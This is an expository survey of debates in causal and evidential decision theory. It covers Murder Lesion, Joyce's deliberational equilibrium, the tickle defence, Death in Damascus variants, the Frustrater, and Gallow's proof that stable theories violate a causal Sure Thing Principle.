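Her credence that she will shoot is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. Her credence that she has the lesion is 0.21 / 0.28 = 0.75 given that she shoots, and 0.09 / 0.72 = 0.125 given that she doesn't. Shooting is therefore worth −5 if she supposes that she has decided to shoot and 7.5 if she supposes that she has decided not to, so neither act is ratifiable.

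On Egan's reading, causal decision theory requires her to shoot because 4 is greater than 0. Egan thinks this is irrational, because an agent with two options shouldn't choose the one she confidently expects to cause the worse outcome. In *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, Wedgwood finds the counterexamples compelling and outlines a new theory that accommodates them while staying as close as possible to causal decision theory.

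Egan gives a starker example, in which a time traveler wants to save a document lost when the library of Alexandria burned. She could smuggle it out before the fire or try to prevent the fire. While she is unsure which she will do, she may be confident that an attempt to prevent the fire would succeed, because she has good equipment and capable accomplices. But she knows that the fire happened and that nobody can change the past, so she also knows that if she does try to prevent it, she will fail.

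### Joyce's conditions for action

Joyce denies both that causal decision theory requires the assassin to shoot and that not shooting is the only rational choice. He separates the evaluation of an act from permission to perform it, and says that causal decision theorists have always implicitly accepted three principles:

- **Current Opinion Fixes Evaluation.** An agent must evaluate her acts by their causal utilities, using her present credences.
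- **Full Information.** She should act on that evaluation only if her credences take account of all the available evidence about what her acts are likely to cause.
- **Belief in Rationality.** She should act on it only if it is consistent with her being highly confident that she will perform an act with the highest expected utility.

The assassin's initial evaluation satisfies neither condition for action. She now prefers to shoot, which is evidence that she will shoot and therefore that she has the lesion, but the figure of 4 doesn't reflect this evidence. The figure also depends on her being 72% confident that she won't shoot, which means that if shooting is rational, she is 72% confident that she will act irrationally.

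The information requirement covers only evidence that could change how the agent's acts compare. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent can ignore evidence about which boxes she will take.

In Murder Lesion, shooting is better if the assassin's credence that she has the lesion is below 0.5, and worse if it is above. Joyce argues that the assassin can meet both conditions for action only when that credence is exactly 0.5. Both acts then have an expected utility of 0, so learning how they compare gives her no reason to change her mind. She can also be certain that she will act rationally, because either act maximizes expected utility.

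A chance device doesn't solve her problem, although a coin seemed to help the man in Damascus. Suppose she could use a device that gives her a 40% chance of shooting. If the device works independently of the lesion, deciding to use it leaves her credence in the lesion at 0.3. Shooting outright is still worth 4, while using the device is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so she would rather shoot.

### Two ways of updating

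When the assassin becomes more confident that she will shoot, she has to adjust her other credences to match. Joyce describes two ways to do this. In free updating, she holds fixed her credences about the lesion given each act, as Johnny did when he deliberated about the button. In constrained updating, she holds fixed her credences about how people with and without the lesion behave. Both methods lead to a credence of 0.5 that she has the lesion, but they give different credences that she will shoot:

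| Credence | Start | Free equilibrium | Constrained equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the lesion | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Will shoot | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Will shoot, given the lesion | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Will shoot, given no lesion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Has the lesion, given that she shoots | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Has the lesion, given that she doesn't | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

Let x be her credence that she will shoot. Free updating requires 0.75x + 0.125(1 − x) = 0.5, so x = 0.6. Constrained updating gives x = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4. It also keeps x between 0.1 and 0.7 throughout, because those are the shooting rates for people without and with the lesion.

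Joyce connects the methods with different views of free will. Free updating suits a libertarian, who doesn't think earlier causes determine her free choices. She accepts that only 10% of people without the lesion shoot, but she is more inclined to shoot than most people, so she concludes that she is more likely to shoot whether or not she has the lesion. Constrained updating suits a compatibilist, who thinks a choice can be free even if earlier causes produce it. She thinks the 10% figure applies to her too, so however strongly she is inclined to shoot, she still puts her chance of shooting at 10% if she doesn't have the lesion.

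The choice between free and constrained updating often matters less than it does in Murder Lesion. For example, Johnny's equilibrium credence that he will push the button is about 0.101 under free updating and about 0.092 under constrained updating. In Murder Lesion, however, the choice determines whether the assassin leans towards shooting. Joyce prefers constrained updating, under which a rational assassin ends up leaning towards not shooting, and this partly explains Egan's intuition. But he admits that he has no principled argument against free updating, under which she would lean towards shooting. His explanation of the intuition is therefore weaker than his argument that neither act is required.

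### Picking an act and regretting it

Arntzenius evaluates only the credences an agent has in equilibrium and doesn't say whether Johnny should push the button. Joyce also says that decision theory evaluates states of mind rather than actions, but he concludes that once the assassin is in equilibrium, she may perform any act that still has a positive probability. She evaluates shooting and not shooting as equally good, so she can pick either one without judging it better.

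Aumann interpreted the probabilities in a player's mixed strategy as the other players' beliefs about what she will do. The assassin has no opponent, so Joyce takes her credence of 0.4 in shooting to measure how strongly she is motivated to shoot compared with not shooting. She should believe that 40% of people with her motives shoot, but she need not conclude that her own chance of shooting is 40%.

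The assassin in Murder Lesion will regret whichever act she picks. Using the constrained figures, if she picks shooting, her credence that she has the lesion rises to 0.875 and shooting is worth −7.5. If she picks not shooting, her credence falls to 0.25 and shooting is worth 5. Joyce distinguishes a strong principle, which forbids choosing an act one knows one will regret, from a weak one, which forbids it only if some alternative would bring no regret. He rejects the strong principle, which is close to Piaf's maxim. Since both acts in Murder Lesion bring regret, the weak principle forbids neither. Egan's own verdict, that the assassin should not shoot, also conflicts with the strong principle, since she would regret not shooting.

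Joyce considers two explanations of why people with the lesion shoot more often. The first is that the lesion might influence how people pick when they are in equilibrium. The assassin's pick would then be evidence about what her act will cause, but she would have regretted any pick, so her regret doesn't show that she chose badly. The second is that the correlation might not be causal in this way. He thinks the evidence from her pick would then be irrelevant to what she should do, because it comes from reasoning backwards from her pick to facts about her past.

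He adds in the 2009 slides that Weak Desire Reflection also fails in the second case, although he later accepted the principle in print. The averaging equation itself holds, because shooting is worth 0 before she picks and 0.4 × (−7.5) + 0.6 × 5 = 0. Any failure would be in the assumption that her later evaluation deserves more trust than her present one.

The time traveller case is a harder test of the permission to pick. Suppose that preventing the fire is worth 10, smuggling out the document 5, and failing to prevent the fire 0. Given that she smuggles out the document, she is 90% confident that an attempt to prevent the fire would have succeeded, but given that she makes the attempt, she is certain that it will fail. If q is her credence that she will make the attempt, the attempt's causal utility is 9(1 − q). This equals the utility of smuggling out the document when q is 4/9, so she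 is then in equilibrium. Joyce's rule then lets her try to prevent the fire, although she will know as soon as she picks this option that it will fail. Anyone who shares Egan's judgement about this case will think the rule too permissive, even if they are unsure about Murder Lesion.

In the journal version of his paper on regret, Joyce (2012) lowers the value of missing Alfred to −30. The two acts are then equally good when the assassin's credence in the lesion is 0.25. With the population figures from 2009, her equilibrium credence that she will shoot would be 0.2 under free updating and 0.25 under constrained updating. She would lean against shooting under either method, so the choice of method matters less when missing is bad enough.

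### Armendt's defence of the plain theory

Armendt thinks causal decision theory needs neither Joyce's conditions nor Arntzenius's requirement that a rational agent be in equilibrium. Under the theory, the rational act at each moment is the one with the highest causal utility given the agent's current credences. The recommendation changes when her credences change, and each recommendation is right for the credences she has at the time.

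On this view, Egan applies the theory's early recommendation to the assassin's later beliefs. Under the theory, she should shoot if she acts on her initial credences, but not once she confidently expects to miss. The theory never recommends the act that she expects at the time to cause the worse outcome, so it doesn't violate Egan's own principle.

Armendt attributes the intuition against shooting to deliberation that stops after one step. The assassin prefers to shoot, infers that she probably has the lesion and concludes that she shouldn't shoot. If she kept deliberating, she would see that a person who decides not to shoot probably lacks the lesion, and shooting would look better again. Egan gives no reason for stopping before then. Joyce had suggested that loss aversion might explain the intuition, but Armendt replies that Egan emphasises what the assassin comes to expect, not how much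 she fears the worst outcome.

One might still distrust a theory that recommends shooting, then not shooting, then shooting again. Armendt compares it to an adviser, who ought to update his advice as he receives relevant information and is a bad adviser if he wavers for no reason.

Armendt's account has an advantage when an agent gets tired, runs out of time or has something better to do than deliberate. It can then be rational for her to act before reaching equilibrium, and she can still use the plain theory to choose an act. Armendt grants that Joyce would probably agree, since Joyce's information requirement concerns evidence that an agent can get without giving anything up.

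A drawback of the plain theory is that it lets the assassin shoot at the start because she is confident that she won't. Armendt could agree that she should have thought for longer, but he would treat this as advice about seeking information and not as part of causal decision theory. This is consistent, but it moves the objection without removing it. People who think her choice is irrational because she ignored evidence she could easily have had will prefer Joyce's account.

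In practice, the accounts differ less than this suggests. An agent who deliberates for long enough usually has to break a tie. The exact equilibrium can be hard to find in a complicated problem, so Armendt recommends that the agent just pick once she recognises that deliberation is heading for a tie. When there are more than two options, she also needs some way to exclude those that would have zero probability in equilibrium.

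### The tickle defence

For both Joyce and Armendt, an agent's deliberation can give her evidence about herself. Eells's tickle defence of evidential decision theory relies on the same kind of self-knowledge.

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, introduces the defence with an imaginary signal. Suppose Mary's left little finger tickles if and only if box A holds the money. Once she has noticed whether it tickles, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice. She doesn't normally have such a signal, but Eells thought that knowledge of her own beliefs and desires could have the same effect. Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle.

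Khan sets out the reasoning with a gene that causes both lung cancer and a liking for cigarettes, in a world where smoking itself is harmless:

1. The gene affects whether a rational person smokes only by affecting her beliefs and desires.
2. So if she knows her beliefs and desires, the gene makes no further difference to how likely she thinks she is to smoke.
3. Probabilistic independence runs both ways, so whether she smokes makes no further difference to how likely she thinks she is to have the gene.

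An agent who knows her own mind may smoke without treating it as bad news. Similarly, if Mary knows her own mind, her credence that box A holds $10 is the same given either choice. The evidential and causal formulas then both rank taking both boxes a dollar higher than taking box A alone.

David Lewis accepted that the argument works for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge, but he thought decision theory should guide other people too. Huttegger answers that every decision theory idealises. Causal decision theory, for example, requires an agent to weigh every relevant causal relationship, which may also be too hard for her. He thinks a fair comparison should use the best version of each theory.

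### Skyrms's objection

Huttegger thinks the larger problem is that Eells and Jeffrey don't explain how deliberation gives the agent the self-knowledge she needs. Skyrms tried to model this, but his model did not support their conclusion.

Let a be Mary's credence that box A holds $10 given that she takes only that box, and b her credence that it does given that she takes both. The evidential value of one-boxing is 10a, and the value of two-boxing is 10b + 1. One-boxing is better if a − b is greater than 0.1. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, a − b starts at 0.8.

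Skyrms assumes that Mary becomes more confident that she will choose whichever act currently looks better. He also assumes that the difference between a and b shrinks smoothly to zero as she becomes certain of either act, because she then knows her own mind better. Suppose the difference is 3.2q(1 − q), where q is her credence that she will take both boxes. When she is undecided (q = 0.5), the difference is 0.8, so one-boxing looks better and q falls. When q reaches about 0.03, the difference has shrunk to 0.1, the value at which the two acts are equally good. If q fell any further, two-boxing would look better and q would rise again.

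Mary therefore stops at about 97% confidence that she will take only box A. She becomes certain of two-boxing only if she starts out more than about 97% confident that she will two-box. A causal theorist can't accept this result.

Eells replied with a model in which agents feel some urgency to decide and so avoid states of indecision. Huttegger objects that this urgency is a new feature of the agent that her beliefs and preferences don't represent. Eells's model is therefore a new decision theory, and it isn't clear that urgency would lead to two-boxing.

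### Huttegger's model

Huttegger rejects Skyrms's second assumption. Mary's choice is still evidence about box A when she reaches the state of indecision, so she could learn something by reflecting further on her own attitudes. He sees no reason for her to stop just because the acts have the same value at that moment.

In his own model, the agent continues to favour the act that currently looks better, but a separate process brings a and b closer together as she deliberates. This process doesn't depend on how certain she is of either act. Once a and b are equal, they remain equal. In the simplest version, they always add up to 1, and Mary's values could change as follows:

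| a | b | Value of box A only | Value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 |

Mary may lean towards one-boxing at first. As her choice becomes weaker evidence about what is in the box, she moves back towards two-boxing and ends up certain that she will take both boxes. This would happen even if some correlation remained, provided that the difference between a and b fell below 0.1.

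In this simple version, she finishes with a credence of 0.5 that box A holds the money, which is strange for someone who expects to two-box and trusts the predictor. Huttegger attributes this to the assumption that a and b add to 1. If they can vary separately, then under further assumptions she can end up certain that box A is empty whatever she does.

The reconciliation can still fail if Mary thinks the predictor knows more than she does about how she decides. Huttegger says that such an agent doesn't see herself as acting "with integrity", because she thinks something other than her credences, utilities and decision rule influences her choice. He regards agents with integrity as the most natural subject for decision theory. But in Newcomb's problem, Mary believes that the predictor is very reliable, and a defender of one-boxing can say that the predictor may well be reliable because he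 knows more about her than she does.

### Khan's test

Khan applies Huttegger's model to the version of Death in Damascus in which going to Aleppo costs 1 unit:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

Let s be the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo given that he stays, and g his credence that Death will be there given that he goes. The evidential value of staying is 10s and that of going is 9 − 10g, so the two are equally good when s + g = 0.9. The comparison depends on the sum of the two conditional credences, whereas in Newcomb's problem it depended on the difference between them.

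Huttegger's model requires the conditional credences to approach each other but doesn't specify how. Khan thinks the shortest route is the most plausible. On that route, one credence rises exactly as much as the other falls, so their sum never changes. If the sum is above 0.9, the man becomes certain that he will stay, and if it is below 0.9, he becomes certain that he will go. If it is exactly 0.9, he keeps his initial act credences.

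With predictions that are 99% reliable, s is 0.01 and g is 0.99, which add up to 1. Both move to 0.5, where staying is worth 5 and going is worth 4, so the man stays. The evidential formula also recommended staying before he deliberated. On the shortest route, deliberation can never change the formula's recommendation in this problem, because the recommendation depends only on the sum of s and g.

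Joyce's theory instead leaves the man undecided, with a probability of about 0.449 that he goes to Aleppo (0.474 by Khan's figure). An evidential deliberator could also end there, but only if his conditional credences became equal at 0.45 just as his credence in going reached 0.45. Khan reasonably thinks a reconciliation that needs such exact timing looks forced.

The theories are closer on acts than on credences, since Joyce permits the man to stay. But Joyce also permits him to go, while the evidential deliberator ends up with a reason to stay.

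Part of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing an evidential theorist who has a metatickle with a causal theorist who doesn't. Huttegger points out that a sophisticated causal theorist has one too. If her deliberation also made her acts independent of Death's location, and left her with a credence of 0.5 that he would be in Aleppo, she would value staying at 5 and going at 4, so she would stay too. Her decision would then be stable, because deciding to stay would not change her credence about where Death will be. But in Gibbard and Harper's story, the man takes his being in either city as strong evidence that the book lists it, so his decision remains unstable.

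## Objections to equilibrium as the goal of deliberation

Under deliberational causal decision theory, the man in Damascus ends up undecided, with credence 0.5 that he will go to each city. If survival is worth 10 and death 0, each city then has a causal utility of 5, so he has no reason to favor either one. But if Death's predictions are perfect, he knows that he will die wherever he goes. Most objections to equilibrium rely on this difference between the causal utility of his acts and the outcome he expects.

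### Predicted indecision

Schwarz likes to think of indecision as a mental state of its own. It causes an act, as a decision does, but from the agent's point of view, which act follows is a matter of chance. If Death can foresee the act, the undecided man is certain to die, so his indecision is worth 0, not 5. He still doesn't know where Death is waiting, so he thinks a firm decision to go to either Aleppo or Damascus would give him an even chance of survival. Deciding on either one looks better than remaining undecided, but as soon as he decides on one he will prefer the other, so no state is stable.

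Suppose that Death is always right about acts that come from indecision but only 60% reliable about firm choices. Indecision then means certain death. If the man decides on Aleppo, going there is worth 4 and staying in Damascus is worth 6, so his decision isn't ratifiable, and the same goes for Damascus. Schwarz finds it tempting to say that the man should simply choose a city. A 40% chance of survival is much better than none, and the man knows that if he chose the other city instead, he would have the same reason to prefer the first.

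Arntzenius can avoid this objection because he takes indecision to be nothing more than uncertain credences, with no further process for Death to foresee. Schwarz has two worries about this reply. First, he wants decision theory to connect an agent's beliefs and desires with her behaviour and to guide the building of an ideal agent, so he thinks it should give an answer even when no act is ratifiable. Second, a predictor could punish the credences themselves. Death's sister, for example, kills the man if he ends up unsure where he will go.

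Arntzenius sets aside predictors who respond discontinuously to credences, but this doesn't remove the second worry. Suppose the sister becomes gradually more likely to strike as the man's credence in staying approaches 0.5, and is certain to strike at 0.5. A credence of 0.5 is still an equilibrium, since neither staying nor leaving would save him at that point, but he would have been much better off making up his mind.

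In a comment on Schwarz's post, Gallow replies that a deliberational theorist shouldn't treat indecision as an option. Suppose the man adds indecision as a third option, worth 0 wherever Death is. An equilibrium must still exist, and the only one gives credence 0.5 to each city and 0 to indecision. But a man with those credences is undecided between the cities, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision.

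Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but argues that it can still be the solution to a decision problem, and that any theory which allows such solutions has to take their disadvantages into account. The state at 0.5 is an equilibrium only if its value is the average of the two cities' values, and that average ignores Death's ability to foresee how the indecision will end. Gallow's reply protects the theory from contradiction, but it doesn't make this equilibrium a good state for the agent to be in.

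### The value of a mixed decision

Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that the averaging is a mistake in calculation. He compares it to a bet about two pets. An animal shelter will send a new owner two brothers, Tom and Tim, and a fair coin has determined whether they are both cats or both dogs. A $100 bet that Tim is a cat is fair, and so is a $100 bet that he is a dog. A friend proposes that the owner bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat and on "cat" if Tom is a dog, and argues that this is also fair because it is an even mixture of two fair bets. But the owner is certain to lose $100, because Tom's species determines both which bet the owner makes and that the bet loses.

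Plommer finds the same structure in a game with two boxes. A host has foreseen which box the contestant will open and put $100 in the other one. Box A comes with an extra $10. Deliberation ends when she has credence 11/20 that she will take box A. Her credence that the $100 is in box A is then 9/20, and each box has a causal utility of $55, so Arntzenius's status quo is also $55. But if the host foresees which box she will open, she is certain not to get the $100. A mixed decision to take box A with probability 11/20 is worth only 11/20 × $10 = $5.50 to her, and she would rather take either box outright.

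The general reason is easy to state with the notation for ratifiability, in which CU_A(B) is the causal utility of B on the supposition that the agent has chosen A. Let M be a mixed decision that leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. If her credences in the causal situations given each act don't depend on how she came to perform it, then

CU_M(M) = p × CU_A(A) + (1 − p) × CU_B(B)

CU_M(A) = p × CU_A(A) + (1 − p) × CU_B(A)

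In an unstable problem, A looks better than B to an agent once she has chosen B, so CU_B(A) is greater than CU_B(B). Given a mixed decision M, she therefore prefers A to M, and by the same reasoning she prefers B to M, so no mixed decision is ratifiable. For Johnny, a mixed decision to push with the equilibrium probability of 10/99 is worth about −9, while pushing and not pushing are each worth 0.

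The averaging is correct if the host can foresee only the probabilities the contestant settles on, and randomises the location of the money to match. But Plommer thinks Death in Damascus can't work this way, since the point of the story is that nobody outwits Death. The Psycho Button can't either, because if Johnny could choose by something like an internal dice roll unconnected with his mental health, his pushing the button would no longer be evidence that he is a psychopath.

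Arntzenius can reply that a mixed decision, as he understands it, is a set of credences, not an act, so he never has to compare it with pushing or not pushing. He only has to compare those two acts with each other, and they are equally good in equilibrium. Plommer largely accepts this. He thinks Arntzenius is right about which credences a rational agent should end up with, though for Joyce's reason, which is that an agent who believes she maximises causal utility shouldn't expect to perform an act that fails to maximise it.

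Arntzenius loses the freedom from regret that made equilibrium attractive to him. If Johnny finds his hand moving towards the button, his credence that he will push it rises above its equilibrium value and he would rather stop. Either his credences must stay at equilibrium until it is too late to change his mind, which Plommer finds implausible, or he must go through with an act that he now sees as the worse one. This is less of a problem for Joyce, who never promised freedom from regret. Plommer's only complaint about Joyce's rule is that it permits mixed acts as well as pure ones.

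### Ahmed's objections

Ahmed doubts that anyone could be in Johnny's equilibrium and still be an agent. *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* asks how Johnny can be 90% confident that he won't push the button if he is indifferent between pushing it and not. He seems to be forecasting his own behaviour instead of deciding what to do.

Schwarz replies with the example of Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally appealing stacks of hay. An agent in that position can resolve to take one stack and be confident that she will take it, while still liking both equally. So an agent can be confident that she will choose an option without preferring it. But her confidence comes from her resolution, and Johnny can't resolve not to push without making pushing attractive again.

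Schwarz's other reply fits Johnny better. Since Johnny can't rationally decide on either act, some process that doesn't respond to reasons has to select one. He fully controls whether he is undecided and how far he leans each way, but has only probabilistic control over what his body does. Schwarz calls this "reduced agency", which concedes part of Ahmed's point. The reply also brings back the problem of predicted indecision, because a good enough predictor could foresee what the process will select.

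Ahmed's second argument is the comparison with button B, which costs 1 unit more to press than Johnny's button A but is no evidence that he is a psychopath. The following payoffs put numbers on Schwarz's reply that a button's value depends on what else Johnny could do:

| | Johnny is a psychopath | Johnny is not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press A | −90 | 10 |
| Press B | −91 | 9 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

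Between A and doing nothing, Johnny is in equilibrium when he is 10% confident that he will press A and 10% confident that he is a psychopath, since 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0. Between A and B, he should be confident that he will press A, and therefore that he is a psychopath. If he has all three options, he should again be 10% inclined towards A and 90% towards doing nothing. Suppose that he keeps his initial credence of 0.01 that he is a psychopath if he can choose only between B and doing nothing. The causal utilities at the end of his deliberation are then:

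| Options | Credence that he is a psychopath | A | B | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or nothing | 0.1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| B or nothing | 0.01 | – | 8 | 0 |
| A or B | 1 | −90 | −91 | – |
| A, B or nothing | 0.1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

B's value varies from 8 to −91, so Ahmed can't combine the results of separate choices to conclude that A is better than doing nothing. Schwarz adds that the choice between A and B is itself strange, because all psychopaths die whichever button Johnny presses. It is therefore hard to see why saving the fee would indicate psychopathy, unless psychopaths tend to be causal decision theorists.

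The result in the last row of the table is still uncomfortable. Johnny would gladly press B if it were the only button. But when A is also available, he thinks pressing B is worse than doing nothing, even though he probably won't press A.

### The random coin

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, object that an agent in equilibrium wastes money. In their version of Death in Damascus, the predictions are perfect, survival is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. In equilibrium, the agent has a 50.05% credence that she will stay and a 49.95% credence that she will flee. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that she then chooses at random with those probabilities, so she pays for a useless journey about half the time.

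The more serious complaint concerns an offer that Ahmed devised. For $1, the agent can buy a truly random coin, whose outcome Death can't predict, and let it choose her city. Without the coin she is certain to die, and with it she has an even chance of living. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) set the value of survival at $1,000 and assume that travel is free. Wherever Death is, the coin has a 50% chance of sending her to the other city, so its causal utility is 500 − 1 = 499. In equilibrium each city is worth 500, and outside equilibrium one of them is worth more than that, so she turns the coin down whatever her credences are.

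Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational". They trace it to a mismatch between the agent's beliefs and the hypothetical cases she uses to choose. She believes Death will be wherever she goes, but evaluates each city as though his location were unrelated to her choice. Under their functional decision theory, an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would have the best results, and assumes that if the output were different, an accurate forecast of it would have been different too. So she buys the coin. Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of causal decision theory might also recommend buying it.

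Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, defends indifference to the coin when it is free. Compared with going to Aleppo, using the coin would lower the chance of dying from 100% to 50% if Death has already gone there, and raise it from 0% to 50% if Death is in Damascus. An agent who thinks these cases equally likely gains nothing from the coin on average. This fairly describes the agent's reasoning in equilibrium, but it depends on a credence about Death's location that she will give up as soon as she chooses a city.

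Schwarz, in *Dicing with death*, points out that the case assumes Death can foresee how indecision ends but not how the coin lands. He compares the alternatives, with survival worth 10 and a fee of d for the coin. If causal theorists stay undecided and evidential theorists choose the act that is the best news, their average results are:

| What Death can foresee | Causal theorist | Evidential theorist |
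|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only how the coin lands | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The evidential theorist does better only in the third row. Even there, Schwarz denies that causal decision theory recommends indecision, because an agent who is certain to die if she stays undecided should prefer any firm choice. But buying the coin isn't stable either, because once she has decided to buy it, she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so going straight to Aleppo would give her the same chance of survival for free. Schwarz makes this more vivid by replacing the fee with the loss of both her arms. It does seem odd for her to accept that loss when she could keep her arms and, by her own estimate, be just as likely to survive.

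That leaves her with no rational choice. Schwarz suggests that she could still rank the unstable options by how good each looks supposing she has settled on it, which puts the coin first. This gives the verdict Ahmed wants, but the collapse lemma implies that this rule ranks firm choices by their evidential utilities. A causal theorist who adopts it therefore agrees with evidential theorists about the case that was supposed to divide them.

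### Playing safe

In the random coin case, every option involves some risk of death. Spencer and Wells describe a problem called the Frustrater, in which one option is perfectly safe. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope that contains $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes:

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
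| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells think that the agent should take the envelope. If the predictor is right 90% of the time and divides his errors evenly, people who take a box receive an average of $7.50. But whatever he predicted, the two boxes contain an average of $50, so whatever the agent's credences are, at least one box has a causal utility of $50 or more. Deliberation doesn't help, because the envelope always has a lower causal utility than at least one box, so her credence that she will take it falls to 0.

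Solomon thinks the intuition in favour of the envelope is ordinary risk-aversion. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an agent starts with the worst outcome of an act and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of her probability of doing at least that well. With r(p) = p², for example, a 50% chance of $100 is worth 0.25 × $100 = $25. Suppose her credence is 0.5 that the predictor expected her to take the envelope and 0.25 that he expected each box. Taking box A gives her at least $50 with probability 0.75 and $100 with probability 0.25, so it is worth

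50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25

She therefore prefers the envelope. If she deliberates to equilibrium with the same attitude to risk and a 90% reliable predictor, she ends up about 85% confident that she will take it. Solomon concludes that the Frustrater adds nothing to the older problems of instability and risk. Causal theorists who accept risk-aversion can take the envelope, and those who think risk-aversion is irrational can dismiss the intuition that favors the envelope as they do other risk-averse intuitions.

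A small change to the payoffs makes this explanation less convincing. If the envelope contains $20, an agent with Solomon's attitude to risk never takes it, since one of the boxes is always worth at least $25 to her. But people who take a box still average $7.50, and the envelope seems the better choice. She could take it if she were more averse to risk, but the intuition doesn't appear to depend on how cautious she is. Solomon replies to arguments of this kind that the average relies on the evidential probabilities that causal theorists reject in Newcomb's problem. This reply is consistent, but it requires causal theorists to give up the intuition in this version rather than explain it as caution.

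Solomon also applies risk-aversion to the Psycho Button. He supposes that someone who doesn't press still has a 5% credence that they are a psychopath, and sets the payoffs for pressing at −1,000 if they are and 100 if they aren't. With r(p) = p², pressing is then worth −1,000 + 1,100 × 0.95² = −7.25, so not pressing is ratifiable. This result depends on the 5% credence. Johnny is certain that he isn't a psychopath if he doesn't press, so pressing would then look like a sure gain of 10, which even a very cautious person would accept. The same attitude to risk only lowers his equilibrium credence in pressing from about 10% to about 5%.

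Spencer and Wells think it is rational to take the envelope in the Frustrater case and both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems to show how hard it is to reconcile those choices.

### Stable alternatives

Some philosophers respond by looking for a causal theory whose advice doesn't depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to perform each act. Their motivation, as Gallow explains in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, is that a permission that lapses whenever someone uses it isn't a real permission.

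For a choice between two acts, David James Barnett's theory of graded ratifiability and the theory that Gallow proposed in his guide to managing the news give the same advice. For each act, the agent supposes that she has chosen it and works out how much better it is than the alternative. She then prefers the act with the higher score. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores 1 and one-boxing −1. In Johnny's problem, pushing scores −89 and not pushing −10, so he shouldn't push, as Egan thought. Gallow also considers a Death who is right 90% of the time about people who go to Damascus but only 60% of the time about people who go to Aleppo. Going to Aleppo scores 4 − 6 = −2 and going to Damascus scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the agent should go to Aleppo, whereas an agent in equilibrium would only be 80% confident of going there.

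This method also favours the envelope in the Frustrater. If the agent takes the envelope, it is $10 worse than a box, but if she takes a box, it is $32.50 worse than the envelope.

With three or more acts, pairwise comparisons can form a cycle. In Gallow's example, an 80% reliable predictor puts $50 in box R if he expects the agent to choose P, $100 in Q if he expects R, and $150 in P if he expects Q. P beats Q by a margin of 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. Barnett accepts cyclic preferences like these. Gallow thinks they are irrational, so in his theory the agent goes through the comparisons from the largest margin to the smallest and ignores any that would complete a cycle. She then prefers P to Q and Q to R. Gallow acknowledges that his theory has drawbacks. It sometimes favours an unratifiable act over a ratifiable one, and in unusual cases it favours an act that does worse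 than some alternative in every causal situation.

### The price of stability

Gallow has since proved that every plausible stable theory has a further cost. He calls a theory stable if it produces a complete and transitive ranking of the acts from two things alone: the value of each act in each causal situation, and the agent's credence in each situation given each act. Such a theory must give up a causal version of Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle:

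Suppose the agent's choice does not affect whether E is true, and options A and B are equally rational supposing E is false. Then A is at least as rational as B if and only if A is at least as rational as B supposing E is true.

For example, someone considering a bet that the world will end tonight can ignore the possibility that it does, because no money will change hands in that case. She only has to ask whether the bet is good if the world survives.

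Besides stability, the proof needs two assumptions. An act is irrational if it is certain to yield less than some amount and every alternative is certain to yield more. And for an agent who is neutral about risk, an expected amount counts the same as a known amount. Now consider these payoffs:

| | K₀ | K_A | K_B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Choose B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Let the agent's credence in K₀ be 0.2 whatever she chooses (the proof works for any figure below 0.5). The remaining 0.8 goes to K_A if she chooses A and to K_B if she chooses B.

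1. If K₀ is true, A yields 1 and B yields 0, so A is more rational.
2. If K₀ is false, whichever act she chooses yields 0 and the other would have yielded 1. The acts are perfectly symmetrical, so a stable theory must rank them equally.
3. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is more rational than B overall.
4. Supposing that she has chosen A, the expected values of A and B are 0.2 and 0.8. Supposing that she has chosen B, they are 1 and 0.
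5. The principle also allows her to rescale either pair of values. If she adds a possibility in which both acts yield the same amount, both values shrink towards that amount, and the principle tells her to ignore the addition. Repeating or reversing this lets her add any number to both values in a pair, or multiply both by any positive number, without changing the ranking.
6. Subtracting 0.2 from the first pair and dividing by 0.6 turns it into 0 and 1. This is the symmetrical problem from step 2, in which A and B are equally rational, and that contradicts step 3.

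The proof relies on a stable theory being unable to use the agent's act credences to break the tie in step 2. It also shows where Gallow's theory departs from the principle. Before the rescaling, A scores −0.6 and B scores −1, so his theory favours A. Afterwards, both score −1. A theory that compares how far each act falls short must treat the size of the shortfall as meaningful, but the Sure Thing Principle implies that it is not.

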